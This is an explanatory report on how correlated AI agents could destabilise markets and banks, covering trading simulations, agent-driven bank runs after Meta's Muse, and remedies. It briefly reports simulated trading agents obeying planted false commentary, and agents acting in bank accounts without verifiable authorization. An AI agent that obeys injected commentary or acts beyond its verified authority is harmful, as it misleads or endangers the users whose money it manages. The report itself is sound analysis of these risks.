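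Sensible traders should all buy when a share is clearly too cheap, so the researchers first removed the part of each model's orders explained by the gap between price and value. They then measured how similar the remaining parts were for each of the 21 pairs of models. The similarity was greater when the two models were more capable, as measured by general tests of knowledge and reasoning. The two models' average score on one of these tests explained 58% of the variation in similarity between pairs. Having the same provider made no significant difference.

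Likeness of this kind limits how much a market gains from adding more models. If each model's remainder has variance σ² and the pairwise correlation is r, the average over N models has variance

σ²(1 − r)/N + rσ²

The first part shrinks as N grows, but the second is a floor that adding models cannot lower. Ross and colleagues put σ² at 0.021 and the floor at 0.010, which implies that r is about 0.48. Averaging two models would reduce the variance to about 0.016, and averaging seven would reduce it to about 0.012, compared with 0.003 if the seven were independent.

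The statistical evidence is weaker than the count of 21 pairs suggests, because each of the seven models appears in six of them. The result for providers is especially weak. The paper's appendix lists eight models, two from each of four companies, so any seven of them include only three pairs from the same provider, and even a sizeable effect could go unnoticed in so few. The comparison also leaves out copies of the same model, although most users of one provider's agents would be running the same model.

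Two choices in the method probably make the models look more alike than individual traders would be. The researchers averaged five answers from each model to each description, which removes much of the chance variation between answers. They also subtracted only the response to the gap between price and value, so the correlation still includes any sensible reaction that several good models share to the same analyst's view.

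Ross and colleagues then tested three models separately in a simulated market for a single share. The share's value began at 100, rose to 120 after a third of the 100 rounds and fell to 90 after another third. The other traders bought and sold at random. As language models replaced more of these random traders, the price moved steadily closer to the share's value. With only language models trading, the average error was 1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini did best because it placed the largest orders when the price was wrong.

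In another set of runs, every agent read eight pieces of market commentary each round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. Pricing got worse as more language models took part, and when they made up the whole market, the average error was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. When the value rose to 120, the commentary implied that the share was worth less than 100, so agents that believed it sold when they should have bought. The proportion of orders that moved the price in the right direction fell from 100% with neutral commentary to 68% for Gemini, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet.

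This is a harsh test because all eight pieces of commentary contained instructions to trade on the lower value, and this continued for 100 rounds. Nobody in the market knew the commentary was false, whereas in a real market some investors would see a bargain and buy. The researchers ran each condition only three times with the false commentary and five times without it. Still, the same agents improved prices when their information was accurate and made them much worse when it was false, so an operator can't call a group of agents stabilizing without knowing what they read.

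The good pricing also seems to depend on telling agents roughly what the share is worth. In the market that Ross and colleagues built, each agent saw an estimate of the share's value and only had to notice whether the price was above or below it. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that language models did worse than people in a double auction, in which buyers and sellers both post prices and must find the right one by trading. The models' prices settled less reliably, and model families behaved very differently from one another.

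### Sales triggered by shared risk rules

When agents can trade only one stock, those that agree all buy or all sell together. In Kohli's simulation, investment agents choose among 20 stocks, and an agent that likes one mostly sells others to pay for it. If all the agents like the same stock, its price jumps and other prices sag, but the market as a whole hardly moves.

The agents' opinions are certainly alike in this simulation. Kohli's estimate that they amount to about two independent investors comes from adding up what any two agents have in common. The client's own circumstances account for 40% of the variation in an agent's opinion, and the model for the other 60%. Of the model's part, 48% is common to all providers and 52% belongs to one provider. Two agents picked at random have the same provider 66% of the time, so the correlation between their opinions is

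r = 0.6 × (0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66) ≈ 0.49

A large crowd would vary as much as 1/r independent investors, or about 2.0. That number would be about 6 if clients' own circumstances accounted for 80% of the variation, and 1.5 if they accounted for 20%. The 48% figure comes from the variance floor that Ross and colleagues measured with seven models, so the two studies aren't independent evidence that models behave alike.

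Market-wide selling comes mainly from rules meant to protect each client. Half of the agents have a volatility target and reduce their holdings when prices have been swinging too widely. If estimated volatility is one and a half times the target, the agent sells a third of its shares. Three in ten agents have a loss rule, which halves a client's holdings after their value falls more than 15% from its peak. All the agents estimate volatility from the same prices with the same formula, so many reach their limits on the same day. Their sales then increase the volatility and losses that trigger the rules, much as portfolio insurance sales did in 1987.

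Kohli tried changing the agents' opinions and their trading rules. The table shows how each change affected the fall that the agents cause in the worst 1% of five-day periods.

| Change | Effect on the fall |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | No measurable change |
| Clients' own circumstances count for 80% of opinion | 6% larger |
| Strong random noise in each agent's opinions | 12% larger |
| Sales spread over five days | 24% smaller |
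| Cap on the agents' share of trading | 35% smaller |
| Varied risk rules | 52% smaller |
| The last three together | 63% smaller |

The cap is a circuit breaker that applies only to the agents. Once their combined orders reach 20% of the day's trading, it limits them to 10%. Used alone, it was active on about one day in seven, which would be often enough to be a nuisance. Combined with varied rules and staged sales, it was needed on fewer than one day in 100.

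The best remedy depends on the risk rule. When every agent had a volatility target, varying the targets and formulas reduced the fall by 65%, while spreading sales over five days reduced it by only 19%. The agents were mostly reacting to swings they hadn't caused, and selling more slowly doesn't change those. When every agent had a loss rule, spreading sales reduced the fall by 34%, while varying the rules had no clear effect. Clients have different mixes of shares and cash, so they reach a 15% loss at different times even under the same rule. Each then sells half their holdings at once, and spreading those sales gives buyers time to appear.

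These results come from one researcher's calibrated model. Kohli took share returns from real data for 1990 to 2022, but nobody has data on how many agents follow such rules or how much money they manage. The combined remedy reduced the fall by 59–70% under all 14 alternative sets of assumptions that Kohli tried. Those tests changed the model's numbers but kept its basic design, in which most agents sell mechanically and other investors neither anticipate the sales nor step in to profit from them. The baseline effect is also modest. Agents managing 5% of the market lowered the index by about 1.4% in the worst 1% of five-day periods.

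The agents in this simulation follow formulas, and a language model might decide differently. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, fed the measured decisions of language models into a simulated market. They found that 400 agents that sell when prices fall deepened a crash like the one in 2010 from 9.2% to 17.3%. Automatic halts and loss limits outside the model removed this effect.

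Some models recommend buying after a fall instead. In *Unanimously Bullish*, Zhang (2026) asked Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek every day from February to November 2026 whether to buy or sell each of 24 US shares, mostly in technology. When all three gave a buy or sell call on the same share, they all said to buy 97% of the time in calm markets and nearly 96% of the time after the market had fallen. Users who acted on this advice would have cushioned the falls until their money ran out. But the models were giving opinions on a list of popular companies, and an agent managing a frightened client's savings might behave differently.

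### Whether using different models helps

Kohli found that ten equal providers did no better than September's market, in which one provider had about 80% of users. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion by mathematical argument. It shows that a fault in a shared model affects the whole group of agents, however large the group grows, and that monitoring afterwards can't remove this risk. Nagaraj and Lee propose limiting dependence on any one model in advance. Lee also co-wrote the herding experiment that had reassuring results, but the two works are compatible because agents that never copy each other can still share a fault.

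Nagaraj and Lee's argument concerns an error in the model itself. Most of Kohli's results concern risk rules that react to prices, but Kohli also simulated an error at one provider by giving its agents an overly pessimistic reading of the news for five days. The damage depended heavily on the provider's share of users.

| Agents that get the false reading | Largest fall they cause in the index |
|---|---|
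| One provider with 80% of agents | 1.05% |
| One provider with 40% | 0.67% |
| One provider with 10% | 0.19% |
| All agents, at September's market shares | 1.22% |
| All agents, with ten equal providers | 1.28% |

Using several providers protects the market well against a fault at one of them, but not at all against false news that reaches everyone. The same happened in the market that Ross and colleagues built, though varied rules, staged sales and the cap on trading still reduced the fall there from 1.22% to 0.64%.

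More providers could also reduce crowding into single shares, where shared opinions have their main effect. In Kohli's tests, ten equal providers reduced sudden moves between shares by about 5% when agents traded heavily on their opinions, and made no clear difference otherwise. Giving more weight to clients' own circumstances reduced these moves by 10–15%. A platform worried about its customers all buying the same share may therefore achieve more by learning about each customer than by offering a choice of models.

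Kohli even found signs that varied opinions make market-wide falls slightly worse. The simulation assumes that an order four times as large moves a price only twice as far. If shared opinions have already pushed some prices up and others down, further selling therefore moves the index less than it would in a balanced market. When Kohli instead made price moves proportional to order size, the pattern mostly disappeared, so it is a poor reason to favor a single provider.

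Using different models also helps less if they make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had pairwise correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, while the errors of human forecasters typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. By the same arithmetic as before, the three models together are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, compared with about two for three people.

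Zhang reports an even higher correlation of 0.96 between the models' errors, which makes the three equivalent to only 1.03 independent advisers. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with an expected 64.9% if their errors had been independent. The correlation overstates how similar the models are because it covers only cases in which all three made a buy or sell call, and excludes those in which any recommended holding. DeepSeek recommended selling in 27.5% of its own calls. Most of these must have come when Claude or Gemini made no buy or sell call on that share, since otherwise far fewer than 97% of the joint calls could have been unanimous. When one agent holds while another sells, the difference affects total demand.

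The mix of models that trade can also change from one event to the next. In the simulated markets of *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow* (2026), changing how the software described an event changed which model families traded on it. If a new description leads more of the families that would buy to trade and fewer of those that would sell, the balance of orders shifts sharply even though the installed models are the same, but the balance doesn't change if the description draws in both sides equally. Companies, the media and data vendors choose how to describe events, so an investor who picks an unusual model can't be sure that it will add variety when it matters.

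Counting providers is therefore a poor way to judge the risk. Kohli simulated 240 economies with different settings and tried to use data from the first half of each to forecast the falls that agents would cause in the second half. The concentration of providers had no predictive value. An index based on how much the agents' combined orders varied, together with the market's volatility and how far orders move prices, explained 56% of the variation in the falls. The index had an advantage because Kohli designed it using the same theory of price movements that drives the simulation, but it measures what agents trade instead of which company's model they run on.

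Nobody has yet measured herding by AI agents in a real market. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* notes that standard measures of herding exist, but that none of the studies it reviewed had applied them to live trading by agents or recorded coordination between agents at different firms. One obstacle is that no single firm can see all the trades, and firms can't simply share their clients' data.

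Kohli proposes a way for a regulator to measure the pairwise correlation between clients' trades without seeing anyone's account. Each platform would put its clients' trades on a common scale and add them up, and the regulator would see only the total across all platforms, with random noise added to protect individual clients. The regulator could work out the correlation from how much this total varies, because it varies more when clients' trades are more alike. In a test that treated the simulated agents as 100,000 clients, the strictest privacy setting typically changed the estimated number of independent investors by only 0.2%.

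## Bank runs by depositors' agents

A bank pays each customer in full until its money runs out, so a depositor who withdraws late may get nothing, at least for a while, whereas a trader who sells late in a falling market gets a lower price. Acting early is therefore worth even more in a bank run, and software can act very early. In autumn 2026, Meta's agent Muse started a public argument over whether AI could empty the banks, in which people on both sides used "bank run" to mean two different things.

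### How a sound bank can fail

In 1983 the economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig published a model of bank runs that is still the standard one. Suppose, for example, that 100 depositors each put $1,000 in a bank. The bank keeps $20,000 in cash and lends $80,000 to borrowers who will repay $88,000 in a year. Depositors can take out their $1,000 at any time, and those who wait until the end of the year share whatever the bank has then. If the bank needs more cash before the year ends, it has to sell loans at 75 cents on the dollar.

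In a normal year, 20 depositors have an unexpected expense and withdraw. The cash covers their withdrawals, and the other 80 share the $88,000, or $1,100 each. Depositors who don't need their money early gain nothing by withdrawing early.

Now suppose that m of those 80 withdraw as well. To pay each of them $1,000, the bank has to sell loans worth $1,333. Each depositor who waits then gets

1,100 × (80 − 4m/3) / (80 − m)

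| Patient depositors who withdraw early | Payment to each one who waits |
|---|---|
| 0 | $1,100 |
| 10 | $1,048 |
| 17 | $1,001 |
| 18 | $994 |
| 40 | $733 |
| 60 | nothing |

A depositor is better off waiting unless 18 or more of the others withdraw, so anyone who expects that many withdrawals should withdraw too. If all 100 try to withdraw, the bank can raise only $80,000, so it pays the first 80 people in line and the last 20 lose everything.

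The model has two equilibria, one in which every patient depositor waits and one in which they all run. The bank's loans are equally good in both. A rumor can make the bank fail even if nobody believes it, as long as each depositor expects enough others to act on it. AI agents that read the same headline could each expect the others to withdraw, and so start a run, even if none of them judged the bank to be weak.

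### The speed of a run without agents

The run on Silicon Valley Bank shows how fast depositors can withdraw their money without AI agents. On March 8, 2023, the bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds and needed new capital. The next day customers withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits, or $70 million a minute over a ten-hour day. They were set to withdraw another $100 billion on March 10, but regulators closed the bank that morning. Washington Mutual's customers withdrew $16.7 billion over ten days before it failed in 2008.

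About 94% of the deposits at Silicon Valley Bank were above the $250,000 that US deposit insurance covers. Many belonged to technology companies that had the same few investors, and some of those investors told them to withdraw their money. The depositors acted alike because they had the same advisers and the same reason to worry, and they needed nothing more advanced than online banking.

Unlike the bank in the example, this bank also had real losses. It owned bonds that had lost value when interest rates rose, and it could not turn enough of its assets into cash in a day. Travis Hill, chair of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), drew the lesson that banks can't always sell securities fast enough to cover withdrawals (Ni, 2026, *FDIC floats counting discount window borrowing toward liquidity*). Agents could shorten the time that people still need to notice bad news, decide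 whether to withdraw and log in.

### Muse and the autumn of 2026

People downloaded Muse more than 902,000 times in the six days after its launch on September 8, 2026, according to 鲍's article *Agent“重塑”服务业！Muse重燃“恐慌”，金融股“躺枪* on a Chinese financial news site. Meta had also partnered with PayPal and with Plaid, which connects apps to bank accounts.

On September 22, US financial shares fell by about 2% while the overall market barely moved. JPMorgan Chase lost 3.4%, Wells Fargo 3.9% and Bank of America 3%, and the brokers Charles Schwab and LPL Financial each lost more than 6%. The insurer Allstate and the travel company Booking fell too, so investors seem to have been thinking of customers shopping around rather than panicking. Banks also faced shrinking lending margins that month, and executives at two large banks had given subdued forecasts.

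Five days later, Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, named the worry in *Is an Agentic Bank Run Coming?* He predicted that assistants like Muse could soon move household cash automatically from checking accounts, which pay 0.1% on average, to accounts that pay 3.3% to 5.0%. If every household did this, he argued, banks could lose the cheap deposits that fund their lending, and the whole financial system would have a problem. 金融界's *智能体银行挤兑”要来了？* (2026), a Chinese report on the note, adds that Slok named the online lender SoFi, which pays 4.5%, as one place the money might go.

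Banks began to shut agents out. On October 13, JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank was blocking outside agents from logging in to customers' accounts or acting on them, and cited security risks (Hong, 2026, *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*). "There could be thousands of them," he said (International Business Times, 2026, *Banks are closing the door to AI agents*). Bank of America, Citi and Morgan Stanley also restricted outside agents. By late October, banks were rewriting their terms of service to ban them (Barmann, 2026, *Banks Are Freaking Out Over Personal AI Agents Accessing Customer Accounts*).

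Security is a good reason for such a ban, but the banks also have a commercial one, because the ban also keeps out agents looking for a better rate. Customers of JPMorgan, Wells Fargo and Bank of America earn nothing on about $1.6 trillion of their deposits, according to a Financial Times figure cited in PYMNTS's *AI Agents Wake Up $1.6 Trillion in Sleepy Bank Deposits* (2026).

The most prominent official warning came on November 16 in a speech by Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, titled *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (2026). Barr said that agents might detect differences in yields or signs of financial strain and move deposits automatically, which would leave banks and regulators less time to respond, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). Major banks had already found agents trying to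 act in customers' accounts without authorization that the bank could verify. Barr warned that even legitimate agents could speed up a run and overwhelm the traditional safeguards, according to Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026).

Barr was describing a possibility. Bot Mutiny's *Federal Reserve Governor Warns Agents Could Speed Up Bank Runs* (2026) notes that his speech included no count of affected accounts and no example of a run that agents had caused. News reports often mention the warning alongside a Federal Reserve survey in which 87% of contacts named AI as a risk to the financial system. But the worries Reuters lists from that survey are cyberattacks, complicated financing of AI companies and a fall in AI earnings, not bank runs.

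### A slow drain and a fast panic

Slok's note is about interest rates. A household with $10,000 in a checking account at 0.1% earns $10 a year. At 4.5%, it would earn $450. If many agents act on this difference, large banks lose deposits over months or years, or have to pay more to keep them. Paying 3.3% on all $1.6 trillion would cost the three banks about $53 billion a year.

When agents move deposits to earn higher rates elsewhere, the outflow tends to limit itself, because the bank can raise its own rate and give the remaining agents less reason to leave. In a panic, each withdrawal gives the remaining agents more reason to leave. Raising the rate doesn't help much then, because an extra 2% is little reason to stay at a bank that may close tomorrow, and the higher rate may even look like a sign of desperation.

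Barr mentioned yield gaps and signs of strain together, and the two are connected. Suppose a bank has $100 billion in deposits that pay 0.1%, and has invested the money in ten-year bonds that pay 2%. It earns $1.9 billion a year. If market rates rise to 4.5%, the bonds would sell for only about 80% of what the bank paid, but as long as depositors don't move their money, the bank doesn't have to sell and still earns $1.9 billion a year. If depositors' agents demand 4.5%, the bank loses $2.5 billion a year. If they move the deposits elsewhere, it has to sell the bonds at a loss of about $20 billion. Silicon Valley Bank was in a similar position.

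So a bank like this is sound only while its depositors are inattentive. Withdrawals by agents seeking higher rates could remove that protection well before any panic starts, and a rise in interest rates would give all of these agents the same signal. An agent that has moved money once is also likely to move it again, because it can keep checking whether another bank pays more.

### Reasons to doubt a run by agents

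Many specialists thought the alarm was exaggerated. Crosman (2026), in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, cited technical hurdles and depositors' inertia as reasons why no agent will soon move everyone's money out of the banks. A day later, Vigna (2026), in *Those sleepy deposits that are 90% of your customers are waking up*, conceded that Slok might be premature, but not by much. Analysts at the research firm Bernstein called the doomsday scenarios for finance too simple, according to 金融界's *Meta(META.US)Muse爆火引发金融业担忧* (2026).

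Deposit insurance is the best reason to doubt that households would panic. Few have more than the insured limit of $250,000 at one bank, so most would lose little if it failed. The depositors who had reason to run in 2023 were companies with millions in their accounts. An agent that manages a company's cash is therefore a greater danger to a bank than Muse is, although most of the dispute has been about Muse.

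But insurance discourages an agent from withdrawing money only if the agent takes it into account, and an instruction such as "move my money if the bank looks shaky" doesn't mention it. Insurance may also not cover money that has moved from a bank to an app. When Synapse, which connected financial apps to banks, collapsed in 2024, many customers couldn't reach their savings for months, because the insurance covers the failure of a bank, not of a middleman.

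Transfer limits help less than they seem to. Suppose a bank's customers each have $10,000 and can send out at most $2,500 a day online. If all their agents acted on the same morning, they could remove a quarter of the bank's deposits that day, about the share that Silicon Valley Bank lost on March 9. The limit would still give regulators several days to respond instead of one.

Agents can get past login barriers. Customers share their passwords with agents, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. banks block AI agents in customer accounts* (2026), and an agent that logs in with the right password can look like the customer. Banks can require a code sent to the customer's phone, but some customers will let the agent read their messages too.

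Customer inertia protects banks for now. Muse had 2.8 million downloads by late September, equal to about 2% of the number of US households. Even if every download represented a customer who let Muse move $10,000, the total would be $28 billion, less than 2% of the interest-free deposits at the three large banks. But this protection ends once customers delegate to an agent, which can then move their money on an instruction given months earlier, without further action from them.

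The sceptics also point out that most of the money moves to other banks. Beliūnas (2026) makes this point in *The Agentic Bank Run is coming for banking’s cheapest money*, and also argues that agents will hurt banks' profits long before their deposits. The first point is a good answer to Slok's fear about total lending, because the bank that receives a deposit can lend too, but it doesn't help the bank that loses the deposit. Much of the money that left Silicon Valley Bank also went to other banks.

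### Thirty agents decide whether to leave a fund

In *Ex Machina*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this problem in an experiment with 30 AI agents acting as investors in a mutual fund. Each agent decides, without talking to the others, whether to wait or to *redeem* its share, which means selling it back to the fund at today's value.

The fund has to sell assets to pay those who redeem, and selling in a hurry is costly. Investors who wait bear that cost. Suppose N investors hold one share each, n of them redeem, and the fund has to sell 1 + λ dollars of assets for every dollar it pays out. An investor who waits then gets

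today's value × growth × (N − n(1 + λ)) / (N − n)

where growth is 1.1 if the fund's assets grow by 10%.

For example, suppose a fund has 60 shares worth $100 each, 30 investors deciding whether to redeem, and λ = 0.2. If the assets will grow by 10%, waiting pays $110 when nobody redeems and $89 when the other 29 do. Whatever the others do, every investor should redeem if the assets will shrink and wait if they will grow by more than 23%. If growth is between 0 and 23%, there are two equilibria, as in Diamond and Dybvig's bank.

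Anand and colleagues tested two kinds of AI. *Q-learning* programs start with no knowledge of funds and learn by trial and error over many rounds. Language models read a description of the situation and reason about it. According to the ECB's *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), all the Q-learning agents redeemed when there was some risk that the fund would default, even if the fund was strong enough to survive everybody leaving. The language models never redeemed from a strong fund, but with funds of intermediate strength, identical copies of a model given the same instructions made different choices.

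The Q-learning agents ran because of the *hot stove effect*, named after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. Suppose redeeming always pays 1, while waiting pays 1.5 four times in five and nothing if there is a default, for an average of 1.2. If a learner starts with the correct estimate for waiting and moves it a fifth of the way towards each new result, a single default lowers the estimate to 0.96. This is less than redeeming pays, so the learner rarely waits from then on and gets few chances to correct its estimate. Other agents learn to redeem in the same way, and as more of them do, the actual average payoff from waiting falls.

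The 2025 draft supports this explanation. Q-learning agents redeemed much more readily from a bond fund, which might pay nothing, than from a share fund with the same prospects. The type of fund did not affect redemptions by the language models, which had no losing rounds to learn from.

The language models, by contrast, split because their copies had different expectations of one another. Anand and colleagues had a language model read the agents' written reasoning and record what each agent expected the others to do. In the middle range, some copies expected the others to wait and some expected them to redeem, and each acted accordingly. Economic theory allows both outcomes there, and nothing in the prompt favored either, so chance variation in the reasoning determined which one a copy expected. As the fund's prospects improved, more copies expected the others to wait. The draft also reports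 that the models came close to the best possible result when selling assets was cheap, but failed to coordinate when it was very costly.

The researchers then gave each agent its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the fund's prospects. These differing estimates made the language models act more alike. An agent with a private estimate can guess what the others have probably seen, and so what they will probably do. As in Danielsson and Uthemann's model, an agent on the borderline treats every possible number of other redemptions, here 0 to 29, as equally likely. In the example fund, when growth is about 8%, the average payoff from waiting across those 30 cases equals the $100 from redeeming. If every agent reasons this way, they all wait when their estimates are clearly above 8% and all redeem when their estimates are clearly below it. The Q-learning agents did not respond to the private estimates.

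Each agent's private random number in a congestion game had the opposite effect, because it carried no information about the other agents and only helped the agents choose differently. Agreement isn't always good in a run either. At 5% growth, all the agents in the example would redeem from a fund that would have rewarded them for staying.

Muse and similar assistants are built on language models, so the more reassuring of the two results applies to them. But the experiment leaves out the race to withdraw first. The agents decide at the same moment, and in the main version the fund can always pay everyone who redeems. At a bank, an agent can watch withdrawals mount, and the last depositors in line may get nothing. Language models mostly ignored other traders' orders in Hansen and Lee's experiment. If they also ignored withdrawals, they might not start a panic, but their users would be the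 last to get their money out.

### Insurance, emergency loans and consent

In the example bank, a guarantee of $1,000 to every depositor would remove the reason to run, because waiting could never pay less than leaving. If depositors trust the guarantee, it costs nothing, since the run doesn't happen. On March 12, 2023, the US government went beyond the usual deposit insurance limit and promised to protect all deposits at Silicon Valley Bank.

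Agents could help companies insure more of their deposits under the existing limit. A company with $5 million could have its agent keep $250,000 at each of 20 banks, all of it insured. Such services already exist, but an agent could make them cheap enough for small firms. But an insured depositor has no reason to care whether a bank is sound. Agents told to find the best rate would send money to whichever bank offered it, and reckless banks often offer the highest rates.

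A central bank can also lend to a bank so that the bank doesn't have to sell its loans at a discount. If the example bank could borrow $80,000, it could pay all 100 depositors and repay the debt with the $88,000 from its borrowers, as long as the interest was no more than 10%. The Federal Reserve lends in this way through its *discount window*, but Hill concedes that banks avoid it because borrowing there looks like a sign of trouble. A bank also has to arrange to borrow before the run starts, and Silicon Valley Bank had not arranged to borrow nearly enough.

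Barr called for an explicit check that the customer consents to the specific action, technical limits on what an agent can do, and constraints on its behavior based on both rules and values, according to 信報's *AI丨聯儲局官員警告 智能體自動轉帳或加速銀行擠提* (2026), a Hong Kong newspaper report. A consent check on each transfer would stop an agent that has misunderstood its user or that a thief controls. It would also slow the outflow of deposits, because some people will ignore the request for consent.

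In a panic, the same check only slows the run to human speed, which was already too fast in 2023. The check might even spread the alarm. If a hundred thousand customers get a message at 9:05 asking whether their agent may withdraw everything, many who had heard nothing about the bank will conclude that something is wrong. The request for consent then becomes a common signal itself. A message that also told customers how much of their money was insured would be less likely to alarm them.

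### Treating agents as deposit brokers

US law calls businesses that place other people's money in banks, or help to place it, *deposit brokers*. A bank that is short of capital may not take deposits from them, and one with barely adequate capital needs permission. Under a 2020 FDIC rule, one sign that a business is a deposit broker is that it has the authority to move a customer's money to another bank. A company whose agent moves savings to whichever bank pays the most would seem to qualify, but one whose agent only compares rates might not.

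The broker rules would reduce a problem that insurance creates by keeping agents from pouring insured money into failing banks that offer high rates. They don't stop agents from withdrawing money, and they could hurt a bank in trouble. Once its capital fell too low, the bank could no longer take deposits from agents to replace the ones it was losing. An agent that knew the rules might withdraw its money before that happened.

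How quickly brokered deposits leave a bank during a run is still in dispute. In *The FDIC should release more data on deposit behavior during bank runs*, Graham (2026) welcomes the agency's analysis of the 2023 failures but argues that it leaves open important questions about regulators' assumptions on this point. In November 2026, the FDIC also proposed rules on how banks may pay financial technology companies for deposit programs that serve trusts and retirement plans, according to PYMNTS's *FDIC Proposal Details How Banks Can Pay FinTechs in Deposit Deals* (2026).

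### Whether a pause calms a run or starts one

Diamond and Dybvig showed that a bank can prevent a run by promising to stop withdrawals in time. The example bank could close its counter after 37 withdrawals, 17 more than the 20 it expects. Depositors who wait would then get at least $1,001 whatever the others did, so nobody would need to run, and the bank would not normally have to close the counter.

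Pausing withdrawals works if depositors fear only each other's withdrawals, but it fails if they also need their money during the pause. Suppose one depositor is a company that would lose $300 if it couldn't pay its staff on time. Waiting is worth $1,100 without a pause and $800 with one, so the company should withdraw as soon as it thinks a pause is more than one-third likely. If many companies' agents estimate that chance from the same published figures, they may all decide to withdraw on the same day, and each withdrawal makes a pause more likely. This resembles the rush to sell before a trading halt.

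Closing banks has both spread runs and helped to end them. In February 1933 the governor of Michigan closed the state's banks for eight days, and people in other states began to withdraw their money in case their banks were next. In March President Roosevelt closed every bank in the country for a week. Government examiners checked the banks before they reopened, and the Federal Reserve stood ready to supply them with cash. Within weeks, people had returned more than half of the money they had been hoarding.

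From 2016, some US money market funds could suspend redemptions if their easily sold assets fell below 30% of the total, and they had to publish their share of such assets. In March 2020, investors withdrew faster from funds that were close to the threshold. The Securities and Exchange Commission abolished these suspensions in 2023. Software can track a fund's distance from a published threshold more closely than any investor did in 2020, which weakens the ECB bulletin's suggestion that circuit breakers could curb withdrawals from funds.

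A pause is therefore most likely to calm a run if depositors can't see it coming, if it covers every bank they might run from or to, and if something has changed by the time it ends. The weekend after Silicon Valley Bank failed was such a pause, because regulators announced the deposit guarantee on Sunday evening, before banks reopened. Agents could keep moving money through a weekend like that one if payment systems ran around the clock.

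A bank could also pause only the transfers that agents start and let customers keep making their own. A company could then still pay its staff, so it would have less reason to withdraw its deposits early. But the bank would first have to identify which transfers agents had started, and customers who learned of the pause might log in and withdraw the money themselves.

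## Who could spread the agents' demand, and whether it would pay them

A bank has a clear reason to slow withdrawals by agents, because it may fail if they all withdraw at once. Users, the companies that run agents, and governments can also spread out demand, but they often have to give something up while other people get most of the benefit.

In an August 2026 report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute sorted the remedies by who can apply them. One risk they describe is "correlated decision-making at scale", their name for the cause of correlated demand surges. They list a compulsory delay between an agent's decision and its action, and circuit breakers that respond to the behavior of all the agents together, as remedies for the price cycles and crashes that can follow. Only whoever runs the shared marketplace or network can apply these. They list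 no remedy for a company that runs just some of the agents. That seems too pessimistic, since a company with most of the users could spread much of the demand by itself.

### What a user gains by holding back

A user can tell an agent to wait, to sell slowly, or to change sellers only for a large saving. The user benefits from this when a less crowded option exists. In Ezaki and colleagues' two-road experiment, an agent on a road with 47 of the 50 drivers could save 69 minutes by switching. Switching would also save the other 46 drivers on that road 1.6 minutes each, or 74 minutes in total, and add about five minutes in total for the three drivers on the other road. The user would get half of the net benefit, so spreading out requires no sacrifice as long as the agent notices the emptier road.

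In a falling market, by contrast, a user who waits to sell helps the other users but doesn't share the gain. Suppose 10,000 agents each sell $5,000 of the same fund at a single daily price, and together they lower that price by 5%. If one user waits until the next day, the fall is one ten-thousandth smaller. The other users gain about $250 in total, or 2.5 cents each. The user who waited may have to sell at a lower price the next day.

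Few users will volunteer to spread out their agents' demand, but few will change a default setting either, so the company that chooses the default has much more influence than any one user.

### Random choice and assigned turns

Suppose 10,000 agents want to use a system that can take 1,000 of them. If each acts independently with probability 0.1, demand exceeds capacity about half the time. These overloads are small, averaging 24 requests above capacity. A coordinator that picks exactly 1,000 agents at random avoids them and fills every place. The second row of the table uses a normal approximation.

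| How the agents decide | Chance of overload | Average number of unused places |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, with probability 0.1 | 49% | 12 |
| With probability 0.1 and a pairwise correlation of 0.01 | about 50% | about 120 |
| Independently, with probability 0.091 | 0.1% | 90 |
| A coordinator draws 1,000 names | none | none |

In a crowd this large, a coordinator helps little if the agents choose truly independently. It helps much more if their choices are even slightly correlated, or if there are only a few agents. For example, when four agents each flip a coin to decide whether to try for one of two places, 19% of the places go unused on average.

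In 1974 the mathematician Robert Aumann described a general form of this arrangement. A coordinator draws a combination of actions at random and tells each player only its own part. If no player can gain by disobeying while the others obey, the arrangement is a *correlated equilibrium*. Traffic lights work this way, since a driver who sees a red light expects the cross traffic to move and is better off stopping.

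An agent has a reason to obey the draw if one request too many spoils the result for everyone who made one. If the draw gives out 1,000 places, an agent with a place expects 999 other requests and should make its own, while an agent without one would make the 1,001st request and should hold back. Mori and Johnson's bar game has a similar structure. With four agents and capacity for two, each agent would win half its rounds under a draw, compared with 28% at the symmetric equilibrium. An agent that isn't drawn loses the round whatever it does, so it gains nothing by disobeying.

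But many systems serve 1,000 of the 1,001 and turn one away. A losing agent that ignores the draw then has a 99.9% chance of a place instead of none, so all 9,000 losers have a reason to try. In these systems, the draw works only if the venue refuses requests from agents that aren't on the list. Where overload hurts everyone, an agent must also trust the others to obey the draw, because a place is worth nothing if hundreds of uninvited agents overload the system.

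The agents could make the draw without a coordinator. Suppose each has its own number from 1 to 10,000, and all of them read the same published random number, such as 7,352. Ordinary code could then admit the 1,000 agents numbered 7,352 to 8,351. In an earlier experiment, a shared number made groups of four act in unison, but here it separates the agents because each also has its own number. Someone still has to keep the list of agents' numbers and make sure no user is on it twice.

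### What a company gains by coordinating its agents

A company that runs agents can assign their turns, add delays or vary their rules. It clearly gains from doing this when the surge would otherwise hit its own servers. Kohli's simulation suggests that slower sales, varied risk rules and a cap on trading would also protect markets at no measurable cost to clients, but the company would share the benefit of that protection with everyone else in the market.

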